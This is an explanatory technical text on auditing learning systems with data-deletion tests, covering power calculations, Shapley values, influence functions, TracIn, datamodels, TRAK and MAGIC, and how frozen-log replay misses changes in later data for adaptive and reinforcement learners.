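An auditor can run a *deletion test*, also called a data-deletion ablation, to find out which past data produced a decision rule. The auditor retrains the system without some of its data and compares the result with the original. In its simplest form, the test is a frozen-log replay, so it isolates what the system learned from the removed data.

1. Choose the unit to remove, such as one record, one person, one source or one week.
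2. Decide which behaviour to measure before seeing any results. A probability or a score is better than a yes-or-no answer, because it can reveal a change too small to flip a decision.
3. Retrain without the unit and keep everything else the same.
4. Repeat the training, with and without the unit, using several random seeds.
5. Remove the same amount of randomly chosen data as a control, since any removal leaves the system with less to learn from.

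A learner that updates by a fixed formula, such as an average, gives the same answer every time, so one rerun is enough. Neural networks usually start from random values and process their data in random order, so two networks trained on identical data can behave differently.

### How many runs a deletion test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a change of 0.5 percentage points in a model's error rate when some of its training data is removed. Even with identical training data, the error rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The auditor trains n models with the data in question and n without it. Each group's average error rate has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 2/n and a standard error of √(2/n) points.

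At the usual 5 per cent level, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold (80 per cent *power*), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Therefore:

0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

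n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.5² = 62.7

The auditor needs 63 runs in each group, or 126 in all. Testing 20 data sources one at a time, with one shared group of unaltered models, would take 21 × 63 = 1,323 runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many.

Real systems can be much noisier than this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter language model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the runs, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. At that level of noise, detecting the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent power would take about 11 runs per group, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These repeat runs invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down.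 The noise estimate was also rough, because with three runs the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation went from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Other behaviours hardly varied across the same three models, which all always reasoned in Greek and at similar length. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise in the behaviour under investigation. For the reinforcement-learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), supporting a claim of a 5-point gain would take 16 seeds per group, and a 2-point gain would take about 100.

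Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The auditor uses each seed twice, once with the data and once without, and analyses the differences within pairs. If paired results have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of a difference in the example above falls from 2 to 0.4, and 13 pairs are enough. But deleting a record can shift every later record into a different training batch, and the shared seed then no longer keeps the two runs similar. Keeping the record in place with a weight of zero avoids this. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to measure how much the paired differences vary.

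Testing each model on more cases measures it more precisely but does not reduce the variation between models, so it does not replace retraining. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these two sources of noise by training two kinds of game-playing agent on the same 30 seeds and evaluating each trained agent several times.

A non-significant result from a few runs does not show that the data had no effect. To support that conclusion, an auditor needs an *equivalence test*, the subject of *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026). The auditor decides beforehand how large an effect could be and still be unimportant, then checks whether the results rule out anything larger.

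### When another record fills the gap

Suppose an app's data contain record A and an exact duplicate, B. Either one is enough to raise the chance that the app sends an evening prompt by 6 percentage points. A third record, C, raises it by another 2 points. Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other remains, but removing both lowers the chance by 6 points. An auditor who deletes records one at a time would conclude that only C matters.

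Deleting one record at a time can miss the influence of redundant data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives an example in which copying every record in a dataset reduced the effect of deleting any single record to zero. Near-copies can do the same, and an adaptive system produces many of them because it keeps making similar choices in similar situations.

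The most direct remedy is *group deletion*, in which the auditor removes all the records from which the system might have learned the same thing, such as every record from one person or every near-copy of one document. It is hard to know which records belong together, and testing every combination of just 20 sources would mean more than a million subsets.

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, gives each record a share of the total effect. A record's Shapley value is the average change in behaviour when it is added to the dataset, taken over all possible orders of adding the records one at a time, starting from an empty dataset. A contributes 6 points in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half, so its value is 3.

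| Record | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 8 |

The Shapley values add up to the whole 8-point effect, while the single deletions account for only 2 points. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied Shapley values to training data and showed that they follow from a few conditions, such as giving equal value to records that always contribute equally. Calculating the values exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, so they instead added records in random orders, stopping each run when more data barely changed the model's performance. They tested the method by searching three datasets for mislabelled records. On two of them, ranking records by single-deletion effects was about as good as checking them at random, while ranking by Shapley value found the errors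 sooner.

However, a Shapley value averages a record's effect over many training sets, including many far smaller than the real one, which the system never had. It can therefore differ from the effect of deleting the record from the actual data. Record A has a value of 3, but removing it from the actual data changes nothing. Copying also affects how much credit each source gets. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who duplicates an entire dataset takes half of its value without adding any information. Shapley values are useful for finding groups worth testing, but the auditor still has to remove a group to show that it changed the system.

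A list of individual scores cannot show some interactions between pieces of data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, in which a behaviour appears only if the training set contains group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Removing groups 1 and 2 eliminates the behaviour, but removing groups 1 and 3 leaves it intact. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of one quarter, so adding up the scores would wrongly predict the same effect from removing any two groups. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores a whole subset at once, by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without it.

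### Estimating the effect without retraining

An *influence estimate* approximates the result of a deletion test without retraining for every deletion. The oldest kind, the *influence function*, comes from statistics. It gives each record a weight of 1 and calculates how the trained model would change if that weight fell slightly. It then assumes that the model keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero, which is equivalent to deleting the record.

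Take a learner that simply averages ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. Removing that number lowers the average to 36 ÷ 9 = 4. For the influence function, the calculation is:

estimated change = (1/N) × (slope of the behaviour) × (inverse curvature) × (slope of the record's loss)

The *loss* measures how badly the model fits a record, here half the squared difference between the average and the number. Its slope is 5 − 14 = −9. The *curvature* measures how quickly the slope of the loss, averaged over all the data, changes as the average moves, and here it is 1. The measured behaviour is the average itself, so its slope is also 1. Dividing by the 10 records gives an estimated change of −9 ÷ 10 = −0.9, close to the true change of −1, and the gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

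In a neural network, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the table would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC is one widely used approximation.

*Gradient tracing* instead follows the training run as it happened. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call their version TracIn. In its ideal form, it measures the loss on a test case before and after every training step that used a given record, and adds up the reductions. The scores of all the records then sum to the total improvement during training. To save work, TracIn uses a few stored copies of the model, or *checkpoints*:

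score = Σ (step size) × (gradient for the record) · (gradient for the test case)

A *gradient* gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. The dot product of a training record's gradient and a test case's gradient is positive if learning from the record also lowers the loss on the test case, and negative if it raises that loss. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of a set of training images and ranked all the images by how strongly each influenced its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two rival methods.

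TracIn, by contrast, keeps the training set fixed and follows the model over time, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains. It therefore doesn't estimate the effect of deleting an example. If the step that used example A cut the loss by 4 and a later step that used example B cut it by 2, A scores 4 and B scores 2, even if B would have made up most of the difference had A been missing.

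A *datamodel* estimates the effects of training data from many real retrainings. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training pictures. For each test picture, they recorded how strongly each classifier favoured the correct answer. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts this margin from which training pictures the classifier had seen, and used each training picture's coefficient as its score.

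Random halves of the data reveal duplicates that single deletions miss. In the example with A and B, the 6-point effect is always present in subsets that contain A. In subsets without A, it is present only when B is included, which is about half the time, so it averages about 3 points. The regression therefore gives A and B a score of about 3 each.

Ilyas and colleagues used their datamodels to choose which training pictures to remove. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures, or 0.4 per cent of the data, was enough to make the classifier misclassify the test picture. But fitting the datamodels required training 300,000 classifiers. Each took only 17 seconds to train on one processor, far less than a large language model needs.

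The method in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of models to a handful. It approximates each network by a linear model, compresses the network's gradients with a random projection and applies a known formula for the effect of leaving out one record. It then averages the results over models trained on different random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero. In Park and colleagues' tests, it matched datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Too much compression can make TRAK less accurate. In one test in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), it identified the single most helpful record 68 per cent of the time with 1,350 compressed dimensions, but only 26 per cent with 450.

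### Testing the estimates against real retraining

Park and colleagues also introduced the standard test of such methods, the *linear datamodeling score*. It has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually 100 subsets that each contain half of the records.
2. Retrain on each subset, usually five times with different seeds, and average the measured behaviour.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the scores of the records in it.
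4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by real result, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If the method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the real order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guesses average 0.

Since the score uses only ranks, a method that reports every effect at twice its true size can still get a perfect score. The score also assumes that effects add up, which the example with four groups violates. It averages over random removals, so a good score doesn't guarantee accuracy for the one source an auditor cares about.

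Noise lowers the score as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared how much a result varied between seeds with how much it varied between subsets. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, the seeds accounted for 3.43 times as much variance as the data. If λ is this ratio and R the number of models per subset, noise multiplies the ordinary correlation by:

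1 ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

Even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.77 with five models per subset, and 0.48 with one. Noise mattered much less for two fine-tuned language models, where the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two models per subset and correct for it, which reproduced the usual five-model score with between a fifth and a half of the retrainings.

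When even a few retrainings would take too much compute, *LoRIF* (2026) recommends the *tail-patch score*. The tester takes the records that a method ranks highest, trains the finished model on them for one more step and measures how much more likely the behaviour becomes. Across nearly all the methods in the paper's comparison, this score rose with the linear datamodeling score. But it measures the effect of adding data at the end of training, so it is weaker evidence about what would have happened without those records in training.

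### From fragile estimates to nearly exact ones

Influence functions became popular in machine learning after 2017. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that their estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the test case and on training settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

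*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the disagreement to three differences between the estimate and the retraining used to check it. Retraining starts from scratch and may settle on a different solution, while an influence function describes a small adjustment to the existing model. Practical versions also include a term that keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. Developers usually stop training before a network has fully converged, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer. Errors from the straight-line assumption and the approximate curvature were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

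Influence functions therefore estimate, quite accurately, how the existing model would change if a developer adjusted it to stop fitting one record while keeping its other predictions much the same. These estimates can help an auditor find suspicious or mislabelled records, but they do not show what the company would have built without those records.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates how one specific model would have turned out without some of its training data, whereas earlier methods predict how a model retrained on other data would behave on average. It fixes the model's starting values and the order of its data, so that only the removal can change the result. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each record's weight would have altered the final behaviour. This derivative through the whole training run, called a *metagradient*,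 gives an exact slope in place of the assumptions behind earlier influence functions. The only remaining approximation is using that slope to estimate the effect of removing a record entirely, as if the effect followed a straight line.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data, MAGIC's predictions had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2, a small language model, with 400 retrained models in *Bergson*, an open-source library of these methods. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the same backward calculation with a few checkpoints, scored 0.387, and EK-FAC scored 0.257.

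Scores from different set-ups are not comparable. Vary and colleagues got a score of 0.464 from EK-FAC on GPT-2 with similar text, but they averaged the estimates from ten models and predicted the average result of several retrainings on half the data.

MAGIC's calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the auditor has to repeat it for each behaviour. For a single behaviour of a CIFAR-10 classifier it took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. Those methods need less computation per behaviour when an auditor has many behaviours to explain, because they can reuse most of their work. However, one metagradient covers every possible removal, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, so an auditor can compare thousands of groups after a single calculation. MAGIC can also score units larger than a record.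 *GUILD* (2026) uses it to score whole demonstrations for systems that learn by imitation.

MAGIC needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard ones do not. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix this by starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but the estimate then leaves out the effect of data used in those first steps. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and it was visibly worse when they removed 20 per cent. An auditor investigating one large supplier may need to estimate the effect of removing that much.

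A prediction for one model may not hold for another. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK can change considerably when only the order of the training data changes. It therefore defines a record's influence by how easily someone could distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it, across many seeds. An auditor investigating a harmful decision by a deployed system needs a prediction for that system. But to judge whether a company's training process would cause the same harm again, the auditor has to average over seeds, which is possible with MAGIC by repeating the calculation for several training runs.

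Which methods are possible usually depends on what the auditor can access. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run, while influence functions can work with the final model and the training data. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. They also show how to confirm an estimate with a small deletion test. They fine-tuned a language model on text about biosecurity, used MAGIC to find the 10 per cent of tokens that helped it most on a biosecurity test, and retrained without them. The model's loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing 10 per cent of tokens at random. This is strong evidence about the tokens as a group, though not about each one.

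### Scoring records within one training round

These methods assume a fixed dataset, but a system that learns by *reinforcement learning*, from rewards for its own actions, keeps creating new data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by studying one round of training at a time. They use a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. In each round, the system acts under its current decision rule to collect a batch of records, then updates the rule on that batch. The batch is fixed within a round, so they can score its records with a version of TracIn.

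The scores measure each record's effect on either the probability of a particular action in a particular situation or a stand-in for the total reward. The stand-in rises when the rule makes better-than-average actions more likely. To calculate it, the researchers reuse the round's batch, including the algorithm's estimates of how much better than average each action was. Some of those estimates are wrong, but the researchers argue that the batch as a whole still points in the right direction.

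The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments, including a frozen lake that an agent must cross, a lunar lander and a motorway. The most harmful records tended to be those where the algorithm had badly misjudged an action. On the frozen lake, for instance, it had often rated a poor move as better than average. In the motorway simulation, the records that most helped a car learn to slow down behind another vehicle changed during training. Early on, they were cases in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the situation. Later, they came mostly from situations where the car was close behind another.

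To check the scores, the researchers went back to the start of a round, removed every record with a negative score and repeated the update. This consistently improved performance across three seeds. When they then filtered the records in every round, training reached its usual best performance in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds, and the final result was better in almost every environment. Removing a similar share of records at random made training worse, so the gains did not come simply from using less data. The researchers tried several filtering levels and reported the best one for each environment, so the reported gains are probably somewhat larger than a user could expect.

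The method also helped make a language model with 2.7 billion parameters less toxic. Filtering removed about half of the records in each round, and the model outperformed standard training in less than half the usual number of rounds. Total running time fell by a factor of about four.

For an audit, the single-round test is more informative than these larger gains. Once filtering has improved the rule, the system collects different data, so the final result reflects both the removed records and the new ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. A score can help explain why Tuesday night's update went wrong, but it can't show how the system would behave a month later if Tuesday's record had never existed. *RL-IF* (2026) tries to follow influence into later rounds, and tests its scores by removing 4,096 records at a time because the effect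 of removing one is usually too small to distinguish from noise.

### Removing a record or removing an input

In the question "Which inputs changed the behaviour?", "inputs" can mean past records or *features*, the kinds of information the system uses, such as temperature or age. Removing a record deletes all the information from one occasion, while removing a feature deletes one kind of information from every record.

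| What the auditor wants to know | What to do |
|---|---|
| Which past records taught the system to behave this way? | Retrain without those records |
| Which features does the present rule respond to? | Change a feature and rerun the same rule, without retraining |
| Could the system have learned this without a certain feature? | Remove the feature from every record and retrain |

Suppose a walking app's rule sends a suggestion with probability 0.7 on a cold afternoon and 0.4 on a hot one. Changing the temperature in one logged entry shows that the rule depends on temperature, but not which data made it do so. Retraining without January's records might show that most of the difference came from a few cold days. Retraining without temperature could leave the app's behaviour almost unchanged if it also uses the date, since the season gives much of the same information. Features, like records,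 can be redundant, so an auditor may have to remove several together. An agent's stored memories are both past records and inputs to its next decision, so deleting a memory can change the agent's behaviour without any retraining.

Ghorbani and Zou found both kinds of influence in one dataset. They valued the records from each of 22 British health centres by how much they helped a model predict cancer. Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the most important feature in a model trained on the whole population, since older people were more likely to develop the disease. But in Nottingham's records, people who developed it did not differ significantly in age from those who didn't. The researchers suspected that differences like this explained the negative value. If so, removing Nottingham's records would help the model use age correctly, while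 removing age would take away its best predictor.

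## Allowing later data to change after a removal

A record can affect both what the system learns and which data it collects next. A replay that uses a frozen log misses the second effect.

Suppose a learner has two options. Option A succeeds 30 per cent of the time and option B 90 per cent, but the learner is not given these rates. Each option's score is its successes minus its failures. The learner picks the option with the higher score, or A if they tie. It tries A first, and A fails. It then tries one more time and settles on an option permanently.

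The table shows every possible course of events when an auditor keeps the first failure, deletes it but leaves the rest of the log fixed, or deletes it and lets the learner gather new data.

| Replay | Second trial | Scores afterwards | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B succeeds (probability 0.9) | A −1, B 1 | B |
| Original | B fails (0.1) | A −1, B −1 | A |
| Deletion, frozen log | B succeeds (0.9) | A 0, B 1 | B |
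| Deletion, frozen log | B fails (0.1) | A 0, B −1 | A |
| Deletion, new data | A succeeds (0.3) | A 1, B 0 | A |
| Deletion, new data | A fails (0.7) | A −1, B 0 | B |

In the original run, the failure leaves A at −1 and B at 0, so the learner tries B. The learner's expected final success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

The frozen log still contains the trial of B. Whether B succeeded or failed, the learner makes the same final choice as before, so the deletion appears to have no effect.

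If the learner gathers its own data, the scores are tied at 0 after the deletion, so it tries A again. Its expected final success rate is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72. The failure raised this rate by 12 percentage points because it sent the learner to B. Replaying the frozen log misses this effect because the log keeps the trial of B that the failure caused.

### The term that a frozen log leaves out

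Rege proves a general version of this result. Let c be one course that later data could take, Q(c) its probability given everything up to the record in question, and F(c) the final performance of a learner that sees those data. Removing the record changes these to Q′(c) and F′(c). For a complete removal, simple algebra gives:

true effect = Σ Q(c) × [F′(c) − F(c)] + Σ [Q′(c) − Q(c)] × F′(c)

The first sum is the expected frozen-log effect over the courses that the original learner might have taken. The second is the effect of the shift in later data. In the example, the frozen-log effect is 0 and the shift contributes 0.72 − 0.84 = −0.12.

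Rege's theorem concerns a record's influence, the rate at which final performance changes as the record's weight changes slightly:

true influence = expected frozen-log influence + Σ Q̇(c) × F(c)

Here Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with the record's weight. The added term is zero if the record does not affect which data arrive later, or if every course leads to the same final performance.

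Running more frozen-log replays does not supply the missing term. Rege shows this with systems in which a learner's internal state is 0 if the first record counts fully and −1 if an auditor removes it. The probability of a later event depends on this state, and final performance is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The probability is 0.5 in every such system when the state is 0, but when the state is −1, it might be 0.12 in one system and 0.88 in another.

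Frozen-log replay keeps the event as recorded, so the removal never changes the result. Even an auditor who knew the probability of every possible log and replayed the removal on all of them could not tell the two systems apart, although the removal greatly lowers expected performance in one and greatly raises it in the other.

### When a frozen log gets the direction wrong

Rege also proves that the frozen-log influence and the true influence can have opposite signs. The proof uses a learner that picks option 1 with probability p and option 2 otherwise. The log-odds of picking option 1, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), change only after a success. They rise by the step size divided by p if the learner picked option 1, and fall by the step size divided by 1 − p if it picked option 2.

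The learner starts with p = 0.25, picks option 1 and succeeds. A step size of (log 3) ÷ 4 raises p to exactly 0.5. The learner then makes one more choice and updates again. For the signs to differ, the proof requires option 1 to always succeed, option 2 to succeed nearly always, and the second step size to be above 1. The table uses a success rate of 95 per cent for option 2 and a second step size of 1.5.

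| Second trial | Probability, original learner | Probability, first success removed | Final p, original | Final p, first success removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 succeeds | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Option 2 succeeds | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Option 2 fails | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

If the learner collects new data after the first success is removed, its expected final p falls from 0.511 to 0.288, so the removal makes it much less likely to pick the better option. Frozen-log replay, which combines the original probabilities with the altered learner's results, gives 0.523 and wrongly suggests a slight increase.

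The error comes from dividing by p. Without the first success, p is still 0.25 at the second trial, so another success with option 1 produces a very large update. The frozen log supplies that success half the time, although the altered learner would pick option 1 only a quarter of the time. (Rege's main text instead explains the reversal with a failed first trial, but that cannot be right for this learner, because a failure does not change it.)

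These steps are very large, since one success moves p from 0.5 to 0.95. For the same kind of learner, Rege proves that the gap between the true influence and the expected frozen-log influence shrinks with the square of the step size, provided the choices stay random enough. Suppose p always stays between c and 1 − c, n choices remain, and the step size η is constant and no larger than c ÷ (1 − c). Then:

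gap ≤ L × n² × η² ÷ (16c³)

L is the steepest rate at which final performance can change with p. Halving the step size cuts this limit to a quarter. But the limit also grows with the square of the number of remaining choices, so the guarantee weakens quickly over a long run.

With c = 0.2, which matches the range of probabilities in HeartSteps, and ten choices remaining, a step size of 0.0001 limits the gap to about 6 per cent of the largest influence that a frozen log could show. At a step size of 0.01, the limit is about six times that influence, which is too loose to be useful, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

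### When the log is enough

The log can reveal the true effect if four conditions hold:

- The learner affects later situations and outcomes only through its choices.
- The auditor knows how the learner updates and how it turns its internal state into choice probabilities.
- There is overlap: the original learner sometimes made every choice that the altered one would make after the same history.
- The auditor can work out from the log how well each possible final rule would perform.

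The auditor then replays the altered learner on each logged run and gives the run an importance weight:

weight = product over later choices of (altered learner's probability ÷ original learner's probability)

The auditor multiplies the weight by the altered learner's final performance and averages the products to get the expected result with new data. The probabilities of each situation and outcome cancel out of the weight, so the auditor does not need to know them.

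The learner in the A and B example fails the overlap condition because it always tries B after the first failure, while the altered learner always tries A. Suppose the learner instead picks the leading option for its second trial with probability 0.8 and the other option with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 runs that begin with a failure of A, the learner then tries A in about 200 and B in about 800. The expected final success rate is 0.72 after a second trial of A and 0.84 after a trial of B, whether or not the auditor deletes the first failure. The original average is therefore 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.816.

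Deleting the failure makes A the leading option, so runs that tried A get a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and runs that tried B get 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average is (200 × 4 × 0.72 + 800 × 0.25 × 0.84) ÷ 1,000 = 0.744. The auditor finds the true effect of −0.072 without new data.

This becomes harder as the number of later choices grows. If a removal changes each choice probability from 0.5 to 0.52, the effective sample size after 100 choices is about 85 per cent of the number of runs. If the removal changes each probability to 0.6, it is only about 2 per cent.

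The calculation also needs many runs, and a deployed system usually has only one. Bottou and colleagues make the same point about Bing, noting that a model that included every causal connection would have a single data point. HeartSteps kept separate estimates for each of its 91 participants, so an auditor could treat them as 91 runs if the participants did not affect each other. The auditor could then estimate, very roughly, the average effect of removing everyone's first day. A news site with one learner for all its readers has only one run.

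### People who react to the system

People can react to the system without making the log insufficient. If a HeartSteps user tires of prompts, the log contains the prompts that caused the fatigue, so the weights account for it without a model of how people tire. The log is insufficient when people react to something about the learner that the log does not record.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) found such a reaction in an experiment with 750 people and a custom music player. Participants first listened as they normally would, then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes and listened again. Those told it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so the descriptions caused the difference.

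The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. This changed behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported trying to influence the algorithms they used in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked so that a platform would not show them too much of the same.

A log of people's songs and clicks may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave if they believed something different about the algorithm. Removing one record is unlikely to change anyone's beliefs, but replacing the learner or announcing that it no longer counts likes could. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be on a real platform, where people usually have to guess how the algorithm works.

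A more practical difficulty is that advertisers on Bing adjust their bids according to the clicks they have received and the prices they have paid. The log records both, so weighting could in principle account for these reactions. But the effects build up over weeks, and the search engine serves thousands of pages a second, so each weight would be a product of an enormous number of ratios. Bottou and colleagues therefore assumed in their Bing estimates that nobody would react. They recommend also tracking measures that may give early warning of a reaction, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

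For very small changes in the scoring, Bottou and colleagues propose a way to estimate how advertisers would react. An advertiser who has found the best bid gains nothing by raising it slightly, so the extra clicks must be worth what they cost. If a slightly higher bid would bring ten more clicks and cost $20 more, a click is worth about $2 to that advertiser. Once the analyst knows these values, they can solve equations for all the advertisers together to predict how bids would shift. The method assumes that advertisers are rational and well informed, and it leaves out those who were not bidding but might start. Bottou and colleagues had not put the full programme into practice.

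### Letting later data respond for a few rounds

An auditor can let a removal affect later data for a limited number of rounds. In Rege's version, the altered learner makes its own choices for k rounds. After that, new data arrive with the probabilities they would have had under the original learner, and the altered learner keeps learning from them until the end. Setting k to 0 gives the expected frozen-log effect, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds, n, gives the true effect.

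Stopping early leaves an error in the record's estimated influence. If the quantities below stay within fixed limits in every round, then:

error ≤ B × S × D × (ρᵏ + ρᵏ⁺¹ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹)

B limits how much the record initially changes the learner, and ρ limits the factor by which each later update multiplies that change. S limits how much a difference in the learner changes the probabilities of the next data. D limits how much expected final performance can vary with what happens in a single round.

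Suppose B is 0.1, S is 1, D is 0.5 and 50 rounds remain. If each update shrinks the difference between the original and altered learners by a fifth (ρ = 0.8), the limit on the error is 0.25 for the frozen log. It falls to 0.08 if later data can change for 5 rounds and to 0.009 if they can change for 15. If the difference never fades (ρ = 1), the auditor has to let the data change for all 50 rounds to guarantee an error below 0.01. The method therefore saves work only when the learner gradually forgets. An auditor can check whether it does by replaying both learners on the same log to see if they become more alike.

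### How much the shift matters in practice

Rege's examples show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. *RL-IF* tested whether accounting for the shift in later data improves influence estimates for reinforcement learning. One version of its estimator follows a record's effect only through later updates, while the full version also includes the record's effect on which data the system collects.

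The researchers trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two consecutive rounds. They picked 100 random sets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each set, letting the altered system collect new data. They used the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method ranks the effects of removals, to compare the estimates with the retraining results.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
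|---|---|---|
| TracIn, which ignores later updates and data | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, later updates and the shift in data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracing a removal's effect through later updates helped considerably, but also modelling how the removal changed later data added almost nothing. This is encouraging for auditors who have only a frozen log. It also agrees with Rege's result for small steps, since both tasks used a learning rate of 0.0001.

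The test doesn't establish the longer-term effect because it had only two rounds, which gave the altered system one chance to collect different data. A deployed system may have hundreds. The study's upper bound on the gap between the two versions grows with the number of rounds, slowly if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ the round number and much faster if the rate stays constant. With a constant rate, a maximum gap of 1 per cent per round compounds to 2 per cent after two rounds and 170 per cent after 100, though the actual gap could be smaller.

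The equal scores also do not show that the shift was small. The full version may have estimated it badly, and scores near 0.2 mean both versions missed most of what determined the ranking. A more direct test would be to retrain after the same removals, separately with frozen data and with new data, and compare the results.

In a third task, a small grid game called FrozenLake, modelling the shift did seem to help. The researchers measured the effects of removing single records by letting the altered system collect new data. The full version's estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.46 for the version that followed only later updates. The standard errors were 0.04 and 0.16 respectively, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The learning rate was 50 times as high as in the robot tasks, and under Rege's theory a higher learning rate should produce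 a larger gap.

The researchers also used the simpler version to filter training data. They ran the system for up to five rounds, removed the most harmful records, and retrained on the rest without collecting new data. On average, training then needed 42.8 per cent less newly collected data to match standard performance. Windows longer than about five rounds brought no further benefit, and the longest sometimes made the selection slightly worse. They warn that over long windows, the recorded data no longer match what the retrained system would have collected.

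### Choosing a method

The frozen log is the easiest place to start. The auditor can replay the altered learner on it and compare the probability the learner would have given each logged choice with the original propensity. In the A and B example, this reveals the problem immediately, because the altered learner would have tried A where the log contains a trial of B. If the two probabilities stay close throughout the log, and people react only to what the log records, the shift in later data is probably small.

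If they change a lot, the auditor has to reweight the log or find new data. A simulator can supply new data, but its errors carry over into the result. In the example, a simulator with option A's success rate wrongly set to 40 per cent gives an effect of −0.15 instead of −0.12. The auditor should check that the simulator reproduces the original log and also test it on a period when the operator used a different decision rule. The first check is not enough by itself because Rege's two systems produce identical logs but respond to the removal in opposite ways.

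For a live rerun, the operator makes two copies of the learner, removes the record's effect from one, and randomly assigns new users to each copy. The copies must learn from separate data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) explains how pooling the data distorts the comparison. On a video platform, for instance, a version that recommends more long videos also changes the other version's training data.

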